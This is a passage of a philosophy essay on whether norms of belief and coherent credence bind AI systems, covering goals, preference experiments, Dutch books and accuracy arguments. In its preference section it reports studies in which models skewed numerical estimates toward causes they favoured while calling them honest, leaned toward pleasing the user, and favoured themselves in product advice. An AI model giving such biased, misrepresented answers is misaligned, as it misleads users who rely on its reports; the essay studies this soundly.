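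Hanson thinks this asymmetry shows that epistemic norms are unlike etiquette. If etiquette forbids flip-flops at a formal dinner, a guest who wears them has broken the rule, even if the rule doesn't matter. The person who ignores the dogs is more like a chess player who ought to move her queen but leaves the game to take a phone call. The norm no longer applies to her, so she hasn't violated it. Hanson concludes that epistemic norms belong to an activity, such as inquiry, and apply to people because they are engaged in it.

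Hanson's explanation of why we needn't form beliefs about everything we see is a good one, but it doesn't show that the norms give us reasons when they do apply. Nobody has to play chess either, and someone who does play may still have no reason to make the best move. A sceptic can therefore accept Hanson's explanation and still deny that the norms bind anyone.

The philosopher David Velleman replies to Enoch that the demand for a reason to be an agent makes no sense. As Flowerree explains his view, a question needs a standard for what counts as a correct answer. We can ask whether castling is allowed at a given point in a chess game, but not how to castle outside any game. Velleman thinks asking for a reason to be an agent, without relying on any standard, is similarly confused. Flowerree considers this a stalemate, because Enoch's side doesn't accept that reasons exist only within agency.

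Flowerree also thinks this reply fails for belief. Alex's question makes sense, because Alex can compare how her life would go with accurate beliefs and with optimistic ones. Flowerree instead bases epistemic norms on agency. An agent has to represent the world in order to change it, and she holds that beliefs are part of an action as paint is part of a painting. If she is right, the norms could bind an AI system that acts, but a system that only produced text without acting would not have this reason to follow them.

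*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers a different defence, arguing that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. In Flowerree's example, a driver who can't think why he is driving still ought to follow the rules of the road. This shows that we can have reasons within an activity without having a reason to take part in it. But the driver's reason seems to be that he might otherwise kill someone, which is a moral reason that Papineau would accept.

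To refute Papineau, one would need a case where nothing of value depends on a belief and there is still a reason to get it right. Thomas Kelly thought that evidence about whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed was such a case, but Papineau would disagree. Papineau calls intuition a "flimsy basis" for believing in special norms of belief. However, he also relies on intuition when he says that John did nothing wrong, and he assumes that moral and personal value give people reasons. The sceptics seem to have a stronger argument than the constitutivists, but their case is much less decisive against those who think that evidence gives reasons by itself.

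### Defects without duties

Sceptics can accept that false beliefs are defective. Flowerree points out that a blunt knife is a bad knife, but that someone using it to tap out a rhythm has no reason to sharpen it. Similarly, training might make truth the standard for a chat model's states, so that a false state is a malfunction, without giving the model any reason to correct it. This is a modest version of the view that training gives a system the function of tracking truth, and the gang's model shows why a stronger version is hard to defend.

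If the norms have no binding force, engineers could still work much as they did before. A hospital could require in its contract that an agent's credences for and against each drug interaction add up to between 0.99 and 1.01, and refuse to pay for an agent that failed the test. The contract would bind the supplier without anything needing to bind the agent.

Norms would also remain useful for predicting failures. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a stated confidence of 0.95 and gets 800 right. A pharmacist who trusts that figure will expect about 50 mistakes, but there will be 200. She needs to know this whether or not the model *ought* to be better calibrated. People who build and use the model would still have duties, since these come from morality and from their promises.

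Those duties could cover almost every subject. Papineau considers the argument that we should avoid all false beliefs because we might pass them on to other people. He rejects it partly because some people will never pass their beliefs on, such as someone stranded for life on a desert island. That objection hardly applies to a chat model with millions of users. But if a false internal state would never affect anything the model said or did, Papineau's view gives nobody a reason to correct it.

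On this view, users could still say that a model's answer was false, that its credences were incoherent and that the company should have tested the model properly. They would have to give up the common complaint that the model itself had a reason to do better merely because it violated an epistemic norm.

### Is AI a special case?

Papineau's argument is about people. If it succeeds, the norm against incoherence by itself gives a pharmacist no more reason to comply than it gives a chat model. But the pharmacist has other reasons to be coherent about drugs, such as her patients' safety, her professional pride and her wish to keep her job. People nearly always have such reasons, so we seldom need to ask whether the norm adds one of its own.

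If a chat model has no interests or duties, we can no longer avoid asking whether norms of belief and confidence have any binding force. We can still see that its credences are incoherent, but the reasons to correct them all seem to belong to people, not to the model. A sceptic could say that these norms never bound human believers either, and that AI has only made this obvious.

That conclusion doesn't follow if evidence gives reasons only to those who can respond to it as evidence. We may hesitate to say that a chat model has reasons because we doubt that it has this ability, in which case we could infer nothing about pharmacists from our hesitation. A better test would be a system that clearly weighed evidence as well as a person does but had no interests, no duties and nobody relying on it. Papineau would say that this system had no reason to believe what its evidence showed, while Worsnip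 would say that it did.

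## Whether AI systems have goals or preferences

Instrumentalism depends more directly than any other view on whether AI systems have goals. Most other views appeal to function, reliability, evidence or value, which needn't depend on a believer's goals. Constitutivists don't need to show that a system has goals unless having beliefs requires having desires, as Stalnaker's definition implies.

### Four meanings of "goal"

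A *training objective* is the quantity that an algorithm adjusts a network's weights to raise or lower. For the predictor, it is the error in predicting the next token. The objective is part of the training process, and the finished system may contain nothing that represents it. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but plenty of people don't want children. Similarly, an objective that rewards true answers may give a model the function of producing them without making it want anything.

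An *instruction in the prompt* gives a system a temporary task, such as flagging any two drugs that interact. A note on a pharmacist's desk becomes her goal only if she adopts its aim, and she then needs the truth about the drugs to achieve it. An agent that plans its work around an instruction may have adopted its aim in a similar way. If so, it has a reason to seek the truth for as long as the instruction lasts.

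A *stable choice disposition* is a lasting tendency to bring about some outcomes over others, however the request is worded and by whatever means are available. If the hospital's agent had such a tendency to protect patients, accurate beliefs about drugs would usually help it protect them, even if no one had asked it to.

A *felt desire* involves pleasure or some other feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* describes a hedonic theory, on which wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. If that theory is right and AI systems can't be conscious, they have no desires. The paper objects that we can conceive of someone who acts from duty without pleasure, and that we could learn what visiting aliens wanted while still unsure whether they felt anything.

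Instrumentalists have to decide whether a goal that a system doesn't feel is enough to give it reasons. If a reason is just a fact about what would promote a goal, a stable disposition to make certain choices could provide the goal. But some people will think that nothing is really at stake for a system that can't mind failing, and experiments on its choices won't resolve that objection.

### Systems that plan

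Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base much of their case on agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. A program recorded each agent's observations as sentences. It then used a language model, gpt3.5-turbo, to rate their importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for each day. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

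By Stalnaker's definition, the agent wanted the party, because it was disposed to act in ways that would make the party happen if its beliefs were true. Interpretationists can reach the same conclusion, since it is hard to make sense of those conversations without mentioning the party. True beliefs were also useful to the agent, such as beliefs about whom it had already invited.

However, the researchers supplied the goal in writing. It can still be the agent's goal, since people also get goals from their employers. But gpt3.5-turbo would presumably have planned a funeral just as readily if instructed to, so the example is better evidence that an instruction can organize an agent's behaviour than that the underlying model prefers anything.

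List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that many AI systems fit a standard definition of an intentional agent, which is something that acts towards goals based on beliefs and desires. He defines desires as representations of a state to be achieved, or as rankings of such states. He answers the objection that AI systems are only mechanisms by saying that people are biological mechanisms too, and we still have to mention their aims to explain why they turn up for work. He argues that if we also need to mention goals to explain what an AI system does, this is good evidence that it has them.

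List's definition is easy to meet. A satnav seems to meet it because it ranks routes by travel time, yet few people would say that it has a reason to believe the traffic reports. List could reply that we can explain the satnav well without calling it an agent. He recognizes that a language model's inconsistent answers to different users might be evidence against its having stable beliefs and desires, and he thinks the question is largely empirical.

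### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable preferences in 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each model had to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B".

To turn these choices into a ranking, they gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

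P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between the two outcomes into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A model whose choices fit such numbers well has roughly a single ranking of all the outcomes.

Larger models fitted better and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. They conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

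The most publicized result was that GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this hierarchy came partly from forcing the models to choose. They had a model rate the same countries on two scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without. The scores were more uniform when the model could be neutral, and a hierarchy appeared when it couldn't. They used rating scales instead of a choice between "A" and "B", so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that some of the apparent preferences may come from how the question is asked.

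The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answered "A" would then seem indifferent between all outcomes, because it would choose each one half the time. This is a sensible way to stop order from distorting the ranking, but the model's answer can still depend on order when it is asked only once.

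*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of several rankings predicts a model's repeated choices better than a single ranking does. It also describes earlier evidence that models' judgements change with the order of the options and the form of the question. If a model has several rankings, a system built on it might have a reason to find out about the drugs when one ranking is active but not when another is.

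### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the choice procedure on seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, which supports the earlier finding that models choose consistently.

A further experiment tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for imaginary competitions. In each competition, the sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

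| Comparison | How often judges preferred the entry named first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could evidently do better work, since urging them to do so improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also did worse work for harmful causes, so they weren't simply ignoring the consequences.

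This is strong evidence against assuming that a model will try to bring about whatever it says it prefers, but weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. A translator who always does her best might hope that one charity gets the money and still translate equally well for another.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a different kind of task. They asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In the prompt, the user added that he had a bet with a friend, and they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In other runs, the researchers swapped the two causes. They set the threshold at the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimate should favor the good cause half the time.

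Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached the good side, while repeatedly describing the estimates as honest.

The two results may be compatible. In the bet, a model can get the better outcome just by giving a different number, whereas in the competition it would have to write a better essay. But Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. That is harder to reconcile with Zhou and Ackerman's findings. Betley and colleagues also inferred the models' moral values partly from the bias itself, so the bias isn't independent evidence that a model already had those values.

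*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour, using several games. It fitted preferences to each model's answers and used them to predict its play in the final round, when players have no later rounds to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than the fitted preferences predicted.

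### Many conversations, many characters

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. As evidence for such dispositions, they cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. An older version of ChatGPT tended to propose a more generous split after playing the responder. Coding agents are more impressive, since they break a large job into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails.

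Goldstein and Levinstein's main worry about attributing goals to AI systems is instability. A small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as means to one goal. Agents also get their objectives from users, and many start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein add, citing Millière, that current training may produce only shallow habits that depend on the prompt.

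They reply that each session may create a new agent with its own goals, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different behaviour in every session. A single goal like that would make the model stable, but it would be a poor basis for a norm of truth.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested how far a model's preferences depend on the persona it adopts. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out, with tasks taken from a pool of 6,000. They then trained a probe on the model's internal activity to predict the utilities implied by its choices.

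Prompting the model to play an evil character changed its preferences so much that they were slightly negatively correlated with those of the ordinary assistant (r = −0.146). But a probe trained only on the assistant predicted the evil character's preferences to some extent (r = 0.243), so the two characters seem to use some of the same mechanisms to rank tasks, even though they rank them differently. In Gemma, adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other could raise the chance that the model chose a task from about 1% to 99%. The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen.

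These results are some evidence that a model's preferences are more than words, at least in Gemma, where an internal state helps to produce the choices. But Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that the model held regardless of which character it was playing.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) prefers to attribute limited states resembling beliefs and desires to language models, as a matter of degree. A sceptic could say that a model's apparent goals and preferences are only role-play, but Shevlin objects that comparisons with role-play usually presuppose somebody who is playing the role. An actor playing Iago has goals of his own, such as getting good reviews. If nothing is playing a model's characters, the comparison with an actor fails.

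### What a preference would give a reason for

If further research established that a chat model had a stable preference, instrumentalists would say that the preference gave the model reason to be accurate only where accuracy helped satisfy it. A model that preferred fewer people to die would have reason to be right about the two drugs when its answer could affect a patient. It might have no reason to be right about the giraffes, since the donation in the bet depends on what the model says and not on how many spots there are.

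A preference for approval could give an AI system a reason to be less accurate, as it would for an agent that wanted few of its flags overruled. Betley and colleagues found a hint of such a preference. In one version of the bet, the model's estimate decided only whether the user or his friend would choose the charity, and Claude models still leaned towards the answer that let the user choose.

The giraffe experiment shows biased answers, but it doesn't necessarily show biased beliefs. The model may have had a better estimate that it didn't report, or its reasoning may have led it to believe the number it gave. Betley and colleagues say the model was either unaware of what it was doing or aware and dishonest. A preference for the good cause could give the model an instrumental reason to *state* a convenient number without giving it any reason to believe it.

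Willoughby's point that accuracy helps with almost any goal may also apply less to an agent that exists for only one session, since a mistake can't hinder its projects years later.

### Separating a goal from a role

An experiment could test whether a model's preference survives a change of role. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) uses part of this design, testing whether models give more favourable advice about a product when it runs on the model they currently take themselves to be. If a model favours Claude when told it is Claude, and ChatGPT when told it is ChatGPT, its preference comes from the role.

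Researchers could test whether protecting patients is a stable goal for the hospital's agent. They would first measure its preferences using many wordings, both orders of the answer options and a neutral option. They would then randomly assign it to act as a cautious pharmacist, as a manager who wants to cut costs or without a role. In each case, its task would be to tidy old prescription records, with no mention of safety, and it would come across a dangerous combination of drugs. Reporting the combination would take time the agent needed for its task, and in half the runs the usual way of reporting would be broken.

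If the preference belonged to the role, the agent would report the dangerous pair when playing the pharmacist but carry on tidying when playing the manager. If it were a stable goal, the agent would tend to report the pair in every role, and would look for another way to report it when the usual one failed. Researchers would also need to check that the agent could report dangerous pairs by telling it to do so in some runs. Zhou and Ackerman used instructions to work harder for the same reason.

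A further test could check whether an agent has a stake in truth. The agent would divide a small number of searches between questions about drugs that a patient was about to take and equally uncertain questions that affected nobody. If it wanted to protect patients and used its beliefs to do so, it should run more searches on the drugs.

Even a clear result might not show whether a goal belongs to the network or only to the assistant it plays. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant by default, and that character might keep its preferences through every change of role in the experiment. An instrumentalist may not mind that these preferences come from training, since people also acquire lasting goals from their upbringing and their jobs. But if the goal belongs only to the assistant, the assistant would have a reason to get the drugs right, while an evil character running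 on the same weights might have none.

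## Whether confidence must be coherent if there are no preferences

Suppose a chat model has no preferences, and has a credence of 0.8 that two drugs interact and 0.5 that they don't. These credences can't lead it into a choice it will regret, because it doesn't prefer any outcome to another. On one influential account of credence, it is doubtful that such a model could have these credences at all.

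### Ramsey and the monk

In an essay published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it". He meant, roughly, how far the believer is prepared to act on it. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, illustrates the idea with Sally, who would rather have a dollar than nothing. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if p is true and nothing if it is false. The more confident she is in p, the closer the bet will come to being as good as the dollar. If U measures how much she values something, her credence is

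cr(p) = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

With a credence of 0.8, she values the bet at four fifths of the way from nothing to the dollar.

This helps explain why it makes sense to put numbers on confidence. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares credence to mass. We can call a lump of iron 2 kg because it balances two standard kilograms. Similarly, we can give a credence a number by finding the price at which someone is indifferent between buying and selling a bet. If credence were only a feeling of conviction, it would be hard to see why it should obey the laws of probability.

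In 2007 the philosophers Eriksson and Hájek objected with the example of a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain he sees across a valley is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, so offering him a bet is pointless. For him U($1) equals U($0), and the formula gives zero divided by zero. They concluded that if this monk is conceivable, no account that ties credences to preferences by definition can be right.

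Elliott concedes that a person's present preferences don't always settle how confident she is. Two people can have exactly the same preferences and different credences, because different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same choices. He therefore thinks it misses the point to reply that nobody is as indifferent as the monk, and that even the monk would surely rather see an end to suffering than get a kick in the shins. He also doubts that Ramsey ever thought preferences always settle confidence, since Ramsey treated beliefs as causes of preferences.

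Elliott's own defence appeals to what the monk *would* prefer. Suppose two monks, Zee and Zed, have different credences and care about nothing. New evidence wouldn't reveal the difference, because it wouldn't make either of them care about anything. But if we gave them both a taste for money without changing their credences, they would accept different bets.

He also describes a see-through robot, Robo, whose head contains one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. An investigator works out what Robo would prefer in each possible state of the desire compartment if the belief compartment stayed the same. Two states of the belief compartment may lead to the same preferences when combined with some desires, but not with all of them. So a state can be a credence of 0.8 because of the preferences it would produce in combination with desires, even if its owner has no desires.

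Elliott accepts that credences are linked to more than preferences. An athlete's low confidence may spoil his performance, and evidence ought to change what people believe. But he gives the link with preferences the most weight, and thinks a state without it wouldn't be a credence.

A lack of preferences therefore doesn't show that a chat model has no credences. If Eriksson and Hájek are right, it could have credences without any link to preferences. On Elliott's view, it needs internal states that would guide its choices in the right way if it had preferences. A model that merely repeated sentences about drugs, and would keep doing so whatever preferences anyone gave it, would have no credences on his view.

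Researchers could try the Robo experiment on a chat model by varying its instructions. If they told it that missing an interaction is four times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag any pair for which its credence is above 0.2. If they told it that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it should flag only pairs for which its credence is above 0.9. A model with a credence of 0.8 would flag the pair under the first instruction but not under the second. If its verdicts changed in this way across many instructions, one of its states would function as a credence.

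But a language model's beliefs may not be separate from its desires. In Betley and colleagues' giraffe bets, models' stated estimates moved towards the answer that would benefit the good cause, so an experimenter who tries to change only a model's goal may change its estimate too.

### Reading credences from a model's answers

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence as its probability of assenting divided by its probability of assenting or dissenting. A model without preferences can therefore have credences in this sense, as long as it answers questions.

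They exclude the model's comments on how sure it is, such as "I am quite sure that p", from the calculation. They think that how sure a model sounds *should* match its credence, and that this is arguably a further norm of coherence. Nobody could test whether a model met that norm if the definition of credence already took account of how sure the model sounded.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject the same ratio. They agree that it should ignore irrelevant words such as "triangle". But "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the claim, and they see no good reason to ignore those. Suppose that when someone asks a model whether two drugs interact, it assigns a probability of 0.08 to "yes", 0.02 to "no" and 0.90 to "I doubt it". The ratio is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8, although the model will express doubt nine times out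 of ten.

Hofweber and colleagues' reason for excluding "I doubt it" supports measuring two things separately, but it doesn't show that the remaining "yes" and "no" reveal the model's confidence. However, including such answers is also hard. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into a single credence.

Another problem is that a model can give "yes" different probabilities for two questions that mean the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight ..." If a model's credence that two drugs interact is 0.8 with one wording and 0.65 with another, it is hard to say which figure to compare with its credence that they don't. If that credence is 0.5, part of its inconsistency with 0.8 might come from the phrasing.

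Researchers also measure confidence by asking a model to state it, or by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. A single stated figure is unreliable because a program picks each word partly at random. Counting answers reduces this problem, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses. One of these is the *temperature*, which makes the probabilities of the possible next words more or less extreme. When a model has only two possible answers, a temperature of T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. The same model can then seem more or less coherent:

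| Temperature | Credence that the drugs interact | Credence that they don't | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.17 |

Keeling and Street suggest using the model's training temperature, typically 1, and drawing words with exactly the probabilities the model gives them. This avoids the distortion, but they still see no explanation of why an answer's frequency should match a credence.

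They think language models plausibly have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. Probes of a model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. But probes could also do this if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims. Even if the activity represents truth in the way a belief does, it may not represent degrees of confidence.

An engineer who only wants well-calibrated numbers from a model could ignore all this. But Keeling and Street point out that many researchers also want models to be honest about their confidence, and a model can be honest about its confidence only if it has credences. Likewise, a system without credences can't have coherent or incoherent ones.

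### A sure loss

If 0.8 and 0.5 are real credences, the oldest way to show that something is wrong with them is to offer the model bets. Suppose the model values bets by their expected payoff in money. It will pay up to £0.80 for a bet that returns £1 if the drugs interact, and up to £0.50 for a bet that returns £1 if they don't. If it buys both at those prices, it pays £1.30. Exactly one bet will win, so it gets back £1 and loses £0.30 whether or not the drugs interact.

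Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the credences had added up to less than 1, the model would have lost money by selling the bets instead. With credences of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, it would sell the two bets for £0.90 and then have to pay out £1. Anyone who values bets in this way will accept some Dutch book if and only if their credences violate the laws of probability.

This loss matters only to something that minds losing. A monk with no preferences would be just as content after buying both bets. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the argument has trouble with ordinary people too. The threat of being exploited shows at most that coherent credences are useful when someone is around to exploit incoherent ones. If someone instead rewarded people for incoherent credences, incoherence would be useful, but that wouldn't make it rational.

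Sensible people also don't always value bets by their expected payoff. Someone who is confident that she won't buy any bets today shouldn't buy a bet on that claim, because buying it would make the claim false.

The textbook suggests a version of the argument that doesn't depend on what the believer wants. It uses an imaginary twin that has the same credences as the chat model but wants only to increase its wealth and always maximizes its expected utility. The twin would be willing to accept the losing bets. The argument assumes that what a believer wants doesn't affect whether its credences are epistemically rational, so if the model's credences are rational, the twin's are too. If the twin's losses show that its credences are irrational, then the model's are also irrational, even though the model will never lose any money.

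This is a better argument because it treats the loss as a symptom of incoherence, not as what is wrong with it. But an instrumentalist won't accept the assumption about twins. She will say that the twin's desire for money gives it a reason to be coherent, and that the model lacks that reason. Worsnip can accept the assumption, since he thinks that the rationality of a belief doesn't depend on goals. But he needs the bets less, because he can already criticize the model's credences on the grounds that no body of evidence supports them both.

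It is also unclear why the twin's losses should count against its credences if losing money isn't itself the fault. The best answer is that the twin values the same thing in two incompatible ways. The two bets together are certain to return £1, but the twin values them at £1.30. That is a kind of contradiction even if nobody ever exploits it. But the contradiction is in how the twin *values* the bets, and the model doesn't value anything.

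### A loss of accuracy

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for coherence that doesn't involve bets. Hofweber and colleagues use it to extend the demand for coherence from outright beliefs to credences. Joyce's argument starts from the idea that a credence should be as close as possible to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its ideal value, so a lower score is better.

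If the drugs interact, the model's credence of 0.8 is 0.2 too low and its credence of 0.5 in the opposite claim is 0.5 too high. The penalty is 0.2² + 0.5², or 0.29. If the drugs don't interact, it is 0.8² + 0.5², or 0.89. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 do better in both cases:

| Credences that the drugs do and don't interact | Penalty if they interact | Penalty if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
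| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |
| 0.615 and 0.385 | 0.296 | 0.757 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

A graph shows why this happens. One axis is the credence that the drugs interact, and the other is the credence that they don't. The ideal credences are (1, 0) if the drugs interact and (0, 1) if they don't, and the coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between these two. The model's pair, (0.8, 0.5), is off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.65, 0.35). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to that point brings the pair closer to both ends of the line. But once a pair is on the line, moving it closer to one end takes it further from the other.

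Joyce proved that something similar holds for any number of claims. If a set of credences violates the laws of probability, some other set that obeys them is more accurate however the world turns out. Philosophers say that the second set *dominates* the first. According to Hofweber and colleagues, the argument applies to language models as well as to people, as long as the models aim at the truth.

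The monk can't dismiss this argument by saying that he has no use for money. If his credences that the mountain is Everest and that it isn't add up to 1.3, some other pair of credences is certain to be more accurate, whether or not he cares. But the argument depends on how accuracy is measured, and it assumes that credences dominated in this way are defective and that accuracy is the right aim.

If we add the gaps without squaring them, the advantage disappears. The incoherent pair has a penalty of 0.7 if the drugs interact (0.2 + 0.5) and 1.3 if they don't (0.8 + 0.5). The pair 0.65 and 0.35 gets exactly the same penalties, and no pair does better in both cases.

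A good reason to prefer squared gaps is that they favour credences that fit the evidence. Suppose a claim is 80% likely to be true on the evidence. With unsquared gaps, a credence of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.32, while a credence of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.2, so the measure favours exaggeration. With squared gaps, the expected penalties are 0.16 and 0.2, so 0.8 does better. But this defence assumes that 0.8 is the right credence, and the aim of getting close to the truth doesn't by itself explain why it is.

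It is also debatable whether every dominated pair is defective. The model can know that a better pair exists without knowing which one to adopt. The hospital's engineers divided both credences by 1.3, which gives about 0.615 and 0.385. This new pair is coherent, but it doesn't dominate the original because it is slightly less accurate if the drugs interact.

A more serious problem arises if the trials support a credence of exactly 0.8 that the drugs interact. The model should then presumably keep that credence and lower its credence that they don't interact to 0.2. But 0.8 and 0.2 don't dominate the original pair either, because their penalty is much higher if the drugs don't interact. In every pair that does dominate it, the credence that the drugs interact is between about 0.62 and 0.67, which is lower than the evidence supports. An evidentialist could object that, on this argument, the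 model is at fault for lacking credences that it ought not to have.

A defender can reply that the argument uses 0.65 and 0.35 only to show that the original pair can't be the best, and doesn't recommend those numbers. This seems right, but then the argument shows only that something is wrong with the original pair if accuracy is the aim. The model still needs evidence to decide how to correct it.

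### Where the aim of accuracy could come from

If a system has no preferences, its aim of accuracy can't come from anything it wants, so instrumentalists can't explain that aim. They can't always explain it even for a system with goals. Suppose the hospital's agent wants to protect patients, and its thresholds are 0.7 for flagging the pair and 0.5 for clearing it. With credences of 0.8 and 0.5, it does both. With the more accurate credences of 0.65 and 0.35, it does neither. If the hospital investigates contradictory verdicts but lets unmarked prescriptions through, the gain in accuracy makes patients less safe.

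Hofweber and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning has made truth part of the standard of correctness for a model's states, that standard applies whether or not the model has preferences. They don't think the argument applies to a model that has only been pre-trained. Training on sufficiently incoherent text, they say, could leave such a model with credences above 0.5 in both a claim and its denial.

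Constitutivists can say that truth is the standard for anything that counts as a belief, however the system acquired it. Both views also have to extend the standard from outright belief to credence. "A belief is correct if it is true" doesn't imply that a credence of 0.8 in a truth is better than 0.7. That is an additional claim about what the standard requires, though a natural one, because a stronger belief in a truth seems closer to being correct.

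Reliabilists already care about how often a system gets things right, and the Brier score can reveal faults that calibration misses. The perfectly calibrated model that always had a credence of 0.5 that a pair of drugs didn't interact has an average Brier penalty of 0.41 per pair. Changing only that credence, so that the model's credences for and against an interaction always added up to 1, would reduce the average to 0.32. A reliabilist who wants credences to be close to the truth, and not merely calibrated, has grounds to criticize the model even if it has no preferences.

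Patients who rely on a model can also supply an aim, but that aim belongs primarily to the company that owes them accurate answers.

Papineau would accept all the calculations. Replacing 0.8 and 0.5 with 0.65 and 0.35 lowers the penalty by 0.045 in either case, but he would say there is no reason to make the change if nobody will ever use the model's credences about these drugs. The accuracy argument doesn't meet this objection. It can show that incoherent credences are defective without appealing to preferences, but only if accuracy is already the standard for them. Even then, the defect doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to fix it.

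### Measuring incoherence

The accuracy argument can also be used to measure how incoherent a pair of credences is. If the credences in a claim and its denial add up to s, moving to the nearest coherent pair lowers the Brier score by (s − 1)²/2. This is 0.045 for a sum of 1.3, but only 0.0002 for a sum of 1.02. A model whose sums always stayed within two percentage points of 1 would lose almost no accuracy from incoherence, even if it violated the norm on almost every question.

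To apply this measure to a language model, researchers would need to fix the temperature and word both the claim and its denial in many ways. They could then compare the mismatch between the model's credences in the claim and its denial with the variation between wordings of the same claim. If rewording a claim typically shifts the model's credence by 0.15, then credences in a claim and its denial that sum to 1.15 are weak evidence of a special problem with negation. A sum that stayed near 1.3 across all the wordings would be much better evidence that the model's credences are incoherent.

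Hofweber and colleagues leave the question of how well language models meet norms of coherence to future work. Even if an ordinary chat model's credences reliably added up to 1.3, they might still reflect a disagreement in its training text.

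## Whether training rewards truth

If training gives a system's states their function, then that function depends on what training rewarded. A true answer can earn a reward because it is true, or because it has some other feature that true answers usually have, such as pleasing a rater. To find out which, we need cases where an answer is true but lacks the other feature, or has that feature but is false.

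For example, when most people wrongly think that two drugs are safe together, rewarding a model for calling them safe selects for agreement with people, while rewarding it for calling them dangerous selects for truth. If training includes no cases where truth and popular opinion differ, the function may be as indeterminate as that of the toad's response to small, dark, moving things.

### Matching the text

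Pre-training rewards a network for giving a high probability to whatever comes next in the text, including people's mistakes. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework for studying *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. It defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces even a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. One can therefore fully describe success in pre-training without mentioning truth.

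A developer could try to close the gap by using only true text, which Hofweber and colleagues thought could make truth part of the standard for a model's states. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model trained on text without any errors should still be expected to produce some. Their proof compares producing true statements with recognizing them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the text and half random errors, and use the model to sort them by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

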